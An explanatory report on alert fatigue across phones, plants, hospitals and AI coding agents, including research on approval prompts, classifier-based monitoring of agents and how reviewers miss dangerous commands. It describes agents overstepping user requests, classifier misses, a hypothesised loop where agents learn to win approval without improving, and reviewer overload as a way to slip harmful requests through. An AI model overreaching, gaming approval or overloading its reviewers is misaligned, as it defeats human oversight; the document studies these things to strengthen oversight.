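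iPhones have a bypass rule that leaves the decision to the caller. If the same person calls twice within three minutes, the second call can ring on a silenced phone. The rule uses persistence as a rough sign of urgency, and it works as long as people with trivial news don't redial. For apps, Apple has *critical alerts*, which make a sound even when the owner has silenced the phone. A developer needs Apple's approval to send them, and the owner must also give permission. Apple's approval keeps most apps out of the channel, but the developer of an approved app still chooses which messages to call critical.

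American officials decide what to broadcast to phones as Wireless Emergency Alerts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts*, issuing national alerts began as a wartime power of the President and now involves several federal agencies. AT&T's *Manage Wireless Emergency Alerts* explains that all Wireless Emergency Alerts except state and local tests are on by default, and that users can turn off everything but National Alerts. PolicyRisk reports that the government has used National Alerts only for nationwide tests, most recently in October 2023. Users can turn off tornado and flash flood alerts, which they are far more likely to need.

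| Bypass rule | Who declares the emergency | How the recipient can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| High-urgency incident in on-call software | The team, its monitoring tool or whoever reports the incident | By changing her own notification rules |
| Repeated call on an iPhone | The caller | By turning the exception off |
| Critical alert on an iPhone | The developer of an app that Apple has approved | By withholding permission |
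| Alert about a local threat or a missing child | Weather forecasters, police or emergency managers | By turning off that type of alert |
| National Alert | The President or federal officials | She can't |

### Why people switch off emergency alerts

People who can refuse alerts often do. *The Silent Cell Broadcast Opt-Outs*, published by the alerting software vendor Intersec, cites a 2024 survey by Parker and colleagues in which 17.5% of adults nationally and 29.5% in Texas had turned off at least one kind of cell broadcast alert. The broadcast goes out to every phone in range without recording who receives it, so officials can learn about opt-outs only by asking people.

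The survey doesn't show that Texans opted out because they got more alerts than other people, though frequent alerts are a plausible cause. A journalist interviewed by Texas Standard said that the Austin and San Antonio area had more than a dozen flash-flood alerts in May and June of one rainy season. But the survey followed an earlier national test, so those alerts can't have caused the opt-outs it counted.

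Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, interviewed emergency managers and collected written survey answers from managers and the public. They traced warning fatigue to how often alerts come, how relevant they are and what they contain. They found that fatigue led people to complain, become desensitised or opt out. These are people's own explanations, and the study didn't measure how many extra alerts it takes before someone opts out.

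On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, an evacuation warning meant for people near one fire went to phones across Los Angeles County, home to about ten million people. A correction followed, but more mistaken alerts went out the next morning. The warning mentioned "your area" without naming a place, so someone 30 miles from the fire couldn't tell from the message that it wasn't for her. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), testimony to Congress, lists five things an alert must contain to make people act: its source, the hazard, the location, the time and what to do.

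A mistake like this greatly increases the harm weighed in the bypass test without adding any benefit. If each of ten million people loses one minute, the total is about 167,000 hours. Some of them will also trust the next alert less, or turn alerts off, while other fires are burning nearby. It is hard to say how many did so in Los Angeles, but all three causes that Sutton and Wood identified were present.

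People can opt out of emergency alerts only by category, so someone tired of flood alerts for a river ten miles away can't turn those off and keep the tornado warnings. The alerts do help some people. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, reports that missing-child alerts sent this way had led to the recovery of 165 children by the end of 2023. Officials risk blame if they don't send an alert and someone dies, while an unnecessary alert disturbs everybody else. Sending alerts to a smaller area does more to correct this imbalance than asking people to leave them on.

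### Checking that the monitor is alive

Quiet hours make silence even more ambiguous, because it may now mean that the system is holding back an alert, as well as that the night is calm or the monitor has failed. One on-call firefighter quoted by Sprajcer and colleagues described a similar doubt, saying that after a week without a call "you really start to think is your pager working?"

A regular status signal shows that alerts are still getting through if it tests the whole route to the supervisor. The monitoring program can raise a permanent test alert, which passes through the same rules and message service as a real one and ends at a separate program outside the system. That program raises its own alert if the test alerts stop. The supervisor shouldn't get the signals herself, since hourly all-clear texts would defeat the purpose of quiet hours. One line in the morning digest with the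 time of the last signal is enough. She can check her own phone by sending herself a test page at the start of each shift.

The signal should also show that the monitor is working properly. A monitor can send "still running" every minute while reading the same frozen temperature from a dead sensor. If the signal includes the age of the latest reading, the outside program can detect that too.

The number of missed signals that should trigger an alert depends on how often signals get lost by accident. Suppose the monitor sends one every five minutes, or 288 a day, and 1% go missing at random.

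| Missed signals in a row before an alert | Time to notice a dead monitor | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 minutes | About 3 a day |
| 2 | 5 to 10 minutes | About one every 5 weeks |
| 3 | 10 to 15 minutes | About one every 10 years |

In practice, signals tend to be lost in clusters, because one network fault can block ten in a row, so the last figure is too optimistic. Waiting for the third signal is still worthwhile unless a ten-minute delay matters.

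A failed monitor doesn't always justify waking the supervisor. If it watches for a fault that happens on one night in 500 and would cost 5,000 by morning, the expected loss from leaving it off overnight is 10, well below the 300 it costs to wake her. But whatever stopped the monitor may also have damaged the system. If one in ten monitor failures comes from a power cut that also stops the pumps, and that too would cost 5,000 by morning, the expected loss is 500 and she should be woken.

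### When nobody answers the page

*Escalation* passes an unanswered page to the next person. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* describes an ordered list of people, each with a time limit. The first person gets the page immediately. If she doesn't acknowledge it within her time limit, it goes to the second person, and so on until someone does.

The default limit is 30 minutes, so the third person on the list hears about the problem an hour after the first. That may be fine for a slow website, but in the steam generator example the equipment would have been ruined long before then. A team can work out the limit from the time available. If damage begins after 60 minutes and the repair takes 20, the team has 40 minutes to find someone, which allows ten minutes for each of four people.

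The limit can be much shorter, down to one minute for a single person. A shorter limit brings help sooner if the first person is asleep, so PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies* goes too far in arguing that quick escalation doesn't make a service any more reliable. But it also warns that quick escalation makes the first person more anxious and annoys the second, and a one-minute limit will often wake two people when the first was already reaching for her phone. It's better to spend the first few minutes trying to reach her in several ways. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives the example of a push message followed by a phone call one minute later.

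Paging everyone at once is faster still, but PagerDuty warns that it can leave people unsure who owns the problem. The Australian junior doctors had the same difficulty with alerts that went to a whole team.

Acknowledging a page stops the escalation, which is a problem if the person then falls back to sleep, as the engineer with the failed switch did. PagerDuty has a separate *acknowledgement timeout* that sends the page again after a set time. It is off by default but should probably be on for night pages.

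Escalation also ends eventually, even if nobody responds. GitLab, a software company, publishes a policy for one of its support teams that gives two people ten minutes each to respond and repeats the sequence five times, so escalation ends after two hours. PagerDuty allows at most nine repeats, after which the notifications stop and the incident stays assigned to the last person.

### Pause, proceed or retreat

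The designer should choose what the system does until somebody answers an alert. It can *pause*, staying as it is without taking the next step. It can *proceed* with what it proposed. Or it can *retreat* to a safe state, like a train that brakes when its driver stops responding.

The right default is the one with the lowest expected loss over the time that an answer is likely to take. In these illustrations, nobody answers for six hours:

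| Situation | Pause | Proceed | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent wants to delete old customer records | The agent sits idle: 6 × 10 = 60 | 5% chance of deleting the wrong ones: 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 | Undo the night's work: 200 |
| A website's security certificate is about to expire and needs renewing | Visitors can't reach the site: 3,000 | 1% chance of a faulty renewal: 0.01 × 500 = 5 | Replace the site with a notice: 2,000 |
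| A shop's software is charging some customers twice, and a fix is ready but untested | The double charges continue: 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 | 30% chance that the fix makes things worse: 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 | Stop taking payments: 1,500 |

Pausing is right when the current state is stable and the next step would be hard to undo. It is easy to overuse because it feels cautious. In the hard-stop trial at Penn Medicine, blocking an order was a kind of pause, and it made four patients wait too long for drugs they needed.

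A system should proceed without a reply when a mistake would be small or reversible and delay would do real harm. The Shanghai hospital's system did this when a pharmacist didn't reply about a disputed prescription. Someone should review such cases afterwards, because a pharmacist who was too busy with another patient to reply hasn't approved the decision.

A system should retreat to a safe state when its present state is causing harm or may soon do so, as at Milford Haven before the explosion. Retreating has its own drawbacks, though, and some systems have no safe state to retreat to. Switching off a ventilator isn't safe, so it has to keep running and alert someone else.

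The best default can change during the night. An agent can reasonably hold a database change for an hour, but if the database will run out of space at 4:00, the agent should fall back to a safer option before then, perhaps by refusing new uploads. The page should state the default and its deadline, for example "payments stop at 2:30 unless you reply", so that a supervisor who agrees can go back to sleep without replying.

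## Approval prompts from AI agents

An agent that waits for approval before deleting old customer records does no harm while its user sleeps. When she is at her desk, the pauses delay her work, because the agent may ask before every command and do nothing until she answers.

Approval fatigue can be harder to detect than fatigue with ordinary alerts. When an operator stops responding to alarms, the log may show that nobody acknowledged them. But a user who stops reading approval prompts still clicks "allow" to get the agent moving, so the log shows the same approval whether or not she read the command.

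Clicking without reading saves a lot of time. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, careful review takes an hour and 40 minutes, while clicking "allow" 200 times takes perhaps five minutes. (The figures are illustrative.)

Some people don't even want to click. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't told the user what she needed to know. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

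### What a 97% approval rate means

Much of the data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

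These figures don't prove that people approve small requests with little thought and consider big ones carefully, though people may well do so. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. The rise since March could have happened because users became less careful or because the agent started proposing better commands.

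Plans may also be wrong more often because they contain more choices. If a plan has 16 choices and a user independently objects to each with 3% probability, the same rate at which she rejects commands, the chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans without examining any single choice more closely than they examine a command. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the same mistake into a plan and a command, then count how many people catch it in each.

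A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives some support to the idea that scrutiny is uneven (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. That figure would include a developer who did so only for requests to read files. Developers who knew about security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear about more of these problems and also approve more actions without close review.

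*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that they trust the agent.

Reading an approval prompt closely may not reveal what the command will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Wang, Li and Tian found that most approval prompts in products on the market show the raw command on a single line (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

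### One dangerous command per session

Researchers can measure how well people catch bad commands only if they know which commands are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt did nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

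Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught about 15% of the commands that it blocked, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

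Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Fatigue within the session probably explains some of that decline, but only a small part of the overall result, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. If they had kept up their early performance, the overall share they caught would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs.

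The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised how many prompts came before the dangerous one. A tester who never reads prompts gets through 50 of them sooner, so the late group might have contained more people who were careless from the start.

These results come from Anthropic, which makes the classifier and published them in an article announcing that the classifier would become standard. The testers had nothing to lose, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of a developer whose own database is at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

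An independent experiment had quite a different result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance.

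Judging from Yan's figures, people who approved each action stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for automatic review. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it's very different from the gap in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which were described in everyday terms, and had just practised judging examples. The number of prompts and the clarity of their wording may therefore matter a lot. However, the two studies aren't directly comparable, because an unrequested email is a different kind of mistake from a destructive command.

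### Automatic review becomes the default

Claude Code's *auto mode*, which Anthropic described in March, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations for them. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no check, but most other actions go to the classifier. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders any action the first flagged.

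Anthropic found that the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The second pass also raised the share of harmful actions missed from about 7% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Because that test had only 52 cases, the true miss rate with the second pass could be from about 9% to 30%.

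These cases may be a better guide to everyday mistakes than the testers' "clearly dangerous" commands. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Employees had caught some of the 52 cases themselves by refusing the action.

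False alarms matter less in auto mode than in a control room. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an illustrative figure), then out of 10,000 actions the classifier blocks about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is correct. Control-room operators would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong that often. But in auto mode the refusal goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually doesn't inconvenience the user.

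Anthropic also compared harm in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weak because Anthropic calculated the percentages from flagged sessions only, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. If each mode had the same number of sessions and 60 serious harms, but the system flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither mode was safer. Users also chose their own mode, and they may choose differently for risky work.

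On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, where many users aren't programmers. Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from coding, so this extension has less support than the original change.

The case for auto mode is strongest for people who had already stopped reviewing anything, because any working classifier gives them more protection than they had. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes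 to live infrastructure.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This stops an agent from trying one route after another, but it leaves the most suspicious sessions to the user, who is the weaker reviewer. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands (85%) that the classifier blocked. Someone who rarely gets a prompt may read it more carefully, but the 17% that testers managed early in a session isn't encouraging. A prompt that follows repeated blocks should at least look different from a routine one and explain why the classifier blocked the actions.

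Anthropic has reduced this risk by never letting the classifier approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which takes more than a reflexive click.

### Experienced users

People who auto-approve an agent's actions may still be watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode, found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

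Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, but as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, and it resembles how plant operators work.

Other explanations also fit the data. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Many interruptions aren't about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent seemed slow, stuck or excessive. The data show that experienced users are paying some attention, but don't show whether they would notice a dangerous command.

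An interruption also has to come before an agent does something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made only afterwards "notification rather than control". A user who presses stop just after the agent has deleted her database is also too late.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run without stopping, but the tester study suggests that under such a rule, people could approve many actions with very little review.

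### When asking less is safer

A rule that demands more approvals could even make things worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how this might happen in a simulation. A program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100, lets those below a threshold proceed, and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity, and then gets worse:

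reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The reviewer's reliability reaches its minimum of 0.2 at 40 reviews past capacity. Requesting approval for too few actions lets dangerous ones through unreviewed, while requesting it for too many tires the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the program asks about everything |
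|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A smaller example applies Turan's formula to illustrative numbers. An agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the program asks about all 100 in random order, the reviewer's average reliability is about 56%, so the reviewer stops between five and six dangerous actions. If it asks about only the 40 riskiest, average reliability is 94%, and if those 40 include nine of the ten dangerous actions, the reviewer stops more than eight.

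Asking less is safer here only because the program is good at choosing which actions to ask about. If its 40 questions covered just five of the ten dangerous actions, the reviewer would stop fewer than five, and asking about everything would be safer. The questions must cover at least six of the ten for asking less to be safer.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption and isn't a finding about real people. If the simulated reviewer never got tired, asking it to approve every action would be safest. One person labeled which actions were dangerous, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

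The tester study makes the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect look especially wrong. If people instead catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, asking about all 100 actions in the example would stop about 1.1 dangerous ones, and asking about only the 40 most worth asking about would stop about 1.5. Eight or nine dangerous actions would get through either way, so cutting the number of prompts helps only a little unless people also get better at judging the ones that remain.

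Someone could also overload a reviewer so that a harmful request gets less attention, which is another reason to minimize routine requests.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Turan simulates a reviewer who tires over a single run of requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" over months as well, and that the way companies design agents contributes to the damage.

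An agent's user has to do her own work and supervise the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can review them, so she starts taking shortcuts, assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As in Bainbridge's irony of automation, she also practises the underlying work less, so she becomes less able to spot mistakes.

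Mitchell and colleagues add a concern that postdates Bainbridge's 1983 paper. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then review later requests even less carefully, and the agent would get better at winning approval without improving at its task.

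Some parts of this argument have much more evidence than others. Studies have found that developers take these shortcuts. The evidence that skills fade comes partly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and none of it comes from people who have spent months approving commands. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one. The tester study doesn't settle the matter because it didn't compare the testers with people who had never used an agent. The testers might have missed most dangerous commands even before they used one.

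One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues rightly reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. But Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervised agents, so some adaptation seems to be happening, though nobody knows how good it is.

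Anthropic responds to careless approval by taking most of the decisions away from users. Mitchell and colleagues would put much more effort into helping users decide well. They suggest asking a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval depends on. They also suggest regular breaks, task rotation, practice without AI, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers notice them.

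The two approaches overlap more than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to act without asking within defined limits, and want related actions grouped so the user can review them together. Both changes would reduce the number of prompts. But automatic review gives users even less practice, because someone who gets three prompts a month has little chance to learn what a bad one looks like. Planted errors could provide that practice.

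Adding a 20-second question to each of 200 daily prompts would take more than an hour a day, and people would soon learn to click through the questions. Extra questions make sense only for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.

### Choosing what to ask about

Companies that build agents broadly agree that asking for approval of every action doesn't work. In responses to a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic both described approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued that agents should ask a person only about higher-impact or uncertain actions. Singapore's guidance for agents suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and wherever users have set their own limits.

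The table compares the main options for a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight. Of these, 700 only read information, 200 edit files in the project folder, and 100 do something else. Twenty of the 1,000 actions need access to other systems, and eight of those are irreversible.

| Approach | Prompts | What it leaves to the person | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change | 300 | Judging each one | She stops reading |
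| Ask by location | 100 | Judging changes outside the project folder | The agent ruins work inside the folder |
| Sandbox | 20 | Setting it up, and judging requests to reach outside | She sets it up wrongly or allows too many exceptions |
| Ask by reversibility | 8 | Judging actions that nobody can undo | The software wrongly treats an action as reversible |
| Approve the plan | 1 | Judging the goal and the method | A later command contains a mistake that the plan didn't show |
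| Automatic review | Usually none | Handling repeated blocks and checking the results | The classifier misses something |

A rule based on location is the easiest of these to apply. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Changes elsewhere in the user's home folder always need approval, partly because the agent could otherwise rewrite its own permissions. Submitting a workflow to run also always needs approval. But location is only a rough guide to harm, because a folder the agent can edit freely may hold the only copy of a year's results.

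A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which the agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. The person configures the sandbox before the task starts instead of approving actions during it. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but need a lot of maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Wang and colleagues also say that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

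Asking for approval only when an action is irreversible is probably the best way to focus a person's attention where it matters. In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made that estimate and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or a test, but even if the true share were five times as high, the user would get 40 prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 300. Reviewing the other actions afterwards may be enough, as long as the user can still undo any damage. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists review afterwards as one of three common patterns, along with approval beforehand and stopping only when the software detects a particular risk.

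Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. If an agent moves files to a folder that empties after 30 days, it doesn't need to ask before each deletion, because the user has a month to notice a mistake.

A user is probably better placed to judge a plan than individual commands, since she knows what she wants. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level detail. She may sensibly agree to "delete customer records older than seven years" and never learn that the command deletes records older than seven months. Plan approval therefore needs another safeguard against faulty commands, such as a classifier or a backup.

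Rules that users write themselves offer limited protection against overreach. In Yan's experiment, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, evidently because most didn't want to decide in advance. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but this group stopped only about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

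"Always allow" buttons approve too much in advance. A user who clicks one after a harmless Python script may have allowed every Python script the agent writes from then on. Auto mode therefore ignores the broadest of these permissions.

When an action still needs a prompt, the prompt should describe what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, and the reports of lost files suggest showing its effects as well as the command. "Run cleanup.py?" gives the user almost nothing to judge. The user can read "Delete 214 files outside the project, with no backup?" in a few seconds and answer it without knowing Python.

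## Measuring alert load and testing whether reducing it helps

Plants, hospitals and software companies that cut their alerts usually judge the result by counting how many are left. A lower count doesn't show whether supervisors notice real problems sooner, or at all. Counting is still a sensible place to start, and process plants have well-established benchmarks for it.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

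The British guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2 use nearly the same benchmarks for the average number of new alarms one operator receives. The IChemE Safety Centre treats about one alarm every ten minutes as the target and more than two as poor. The other columns give the same rates per hour and per day.

| Average new alarms per operator | Per ten minutes | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
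| Target | About 1 | About 6 | About 144 |
| Most an operator can manage | About 2 | About 12 | About 288 |

An average alarm rate can look tolerable even if the operator gets far too many alarms in some hours, so plants also measure alarm floods. EEMUA defines a flood as starting with a ten-minute period that brings more than ten new alarms and lasting until a ten-minute period brings fewer than five. For example, if successive periods bring 3, 14, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood lasts 30 minutes. VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to count only the periods with more than ten alarms. The same flood would then last ten minutes, so two plants with identical alarms can report very different figures.

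The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in alarm flood. That allows about seven hours in a 30-day month, which is longer than the barrage of alarms before the explosion at Milford Haven.

In VanCamp's sample report, the alarm rate averaged 16.5 an hour, just below his example action threshold of 18. But it was 100.7 an hour during alarm floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. Floods must therefore have taken up about 9% of the time, nine times the target.

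The benchmarks come mainly from industry experience. EEMUA published its guide a year after an HSE survey of process plants. Guy (2016) reports in a student dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, that the survey found a typical plant in steady operation produced an alarm every two minutes, a rate that was hard to cope with for long. People generally considered ten alarms an hour acceptable.

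Researchers at Louisiana State University later ran experiments on a pipeline simulator. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, co-written by one of the university's professors, describes two of them. In one, students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded as fast at 10 as at 1, but significantly more slowly at 20. In the other, working refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue. If each alarm takes 26 seconds of work, 30 alarms arriving in ten minutes would take 13 minutes to handle, and the queue would keep growing.

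The journal article *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015) reports the same drop in performance at 20 alarms and recommends no more than one alarm a minute. That supports the usual limit of ten alarms in ten minutes after an upset, which may be cautious for experienced operators. The experiments are much weaker evidence for the daily averages, because each session lasted an hour at most and the professionals had nothing else to do.

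Guy gives EEMUA's formula for an operator's workload as the average alarm rate multiplied by the average response time. At 12 alarms an hour and 20 seconds each, alarms take up four minutes of every hour. At the ten minutes per alarm that the IChemE Safety Centre expects, the same rate would require two hours of work every hour. Twelve alarms an hour is therefore "manageable" only if the operator can do something else for much of the ten minutes while waiting for the process to recover. A plant would benefit from timing its own operators before adopting a benchmark.

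Operators may also ignore alarms when the alarm rate is close to the benchmark. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms. They had 300 to 400 a day, not far above the supposed maximum for one person, but 8,500 during one incident.

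### Two incidents per shift

Google limits the number of incidents an on-call engineer handles, rather than the number of alerts, because one fault can set off many alerts. Google's *Being On-Call* defines an incident as the events and alerts that share a root cause and that the team would discuss in the same review afterwards. Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including diagnosis, repair, writing the review and fixing bugs, so a 12-hour shift has room for two.

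The average has to be well below two incidents per shift for most shifts to stay within that limit. If incidents happen independently and average two per shift, about a third of shifts will have three or more. If they average 0.7, about half of shifts will have none and only about 3% will have three or more. Google therefore expects the typical shift to have no incidents.

Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, gives the same maximum for shifts of 8 to 12 hours, although two six-hour incidents don't fit into eight hours. Sloss, an early leader of Google's reliability teams, also thinks being on call wastes engineers' time if they consistently get fewer than one event per shift. That is hard to reconcile with a typical shift that has none. *Being On-Call* warns instead that engineers lose touch with quiet systems, and recommends putting everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter.

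The six-hour figure is Google's own, and a team that spends one hour on each incident could handle more of them, at least in the daytime. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, an engineer there, says the limit is part of the company's culture and isn't necessarily right for everyone.

The limit has some force at Google because overloaded engineers can, in extreme cases, "give back the pager", which makes the developers who wrote the software take the calls until it improves. Nurses have no similar way to make a manufacturer respond to the alarms from its noisy monitor.

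### A month of alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients.

The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. For example, a nurse with two patients would hear nearly 16 an hour from those two beds alone, compared with the plant operator's maximum of 12.

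Four nurse scientists judged whether 12,671 of the audible alarms, covering six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, were true. They checked the heart trace from all seven available angles and any blood pressure and oxygen signals recorded for the patient. Pairs of judges agreed on 95% of a sample of 300 alarms. The nurses found that 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms were false.

One patient produced 5,725 of those 12,671 alarms. The patient's heart signal was too weak in six of the seven traces, and the monitor undercounted the beats. Because so many of the alarms came from one patient, the 88.8% is hard to apply elsewhere. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

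Many alarms came from poor settings. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but nobody did.

True alarms were often useless as well. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can be fatal, but guidelines call for drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the count of true alarms for this rhythm was 168, and 12 of those were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and only one of the six patients who had them survived. Staff would have had to check roughly 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms for each of these episodes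 they found.

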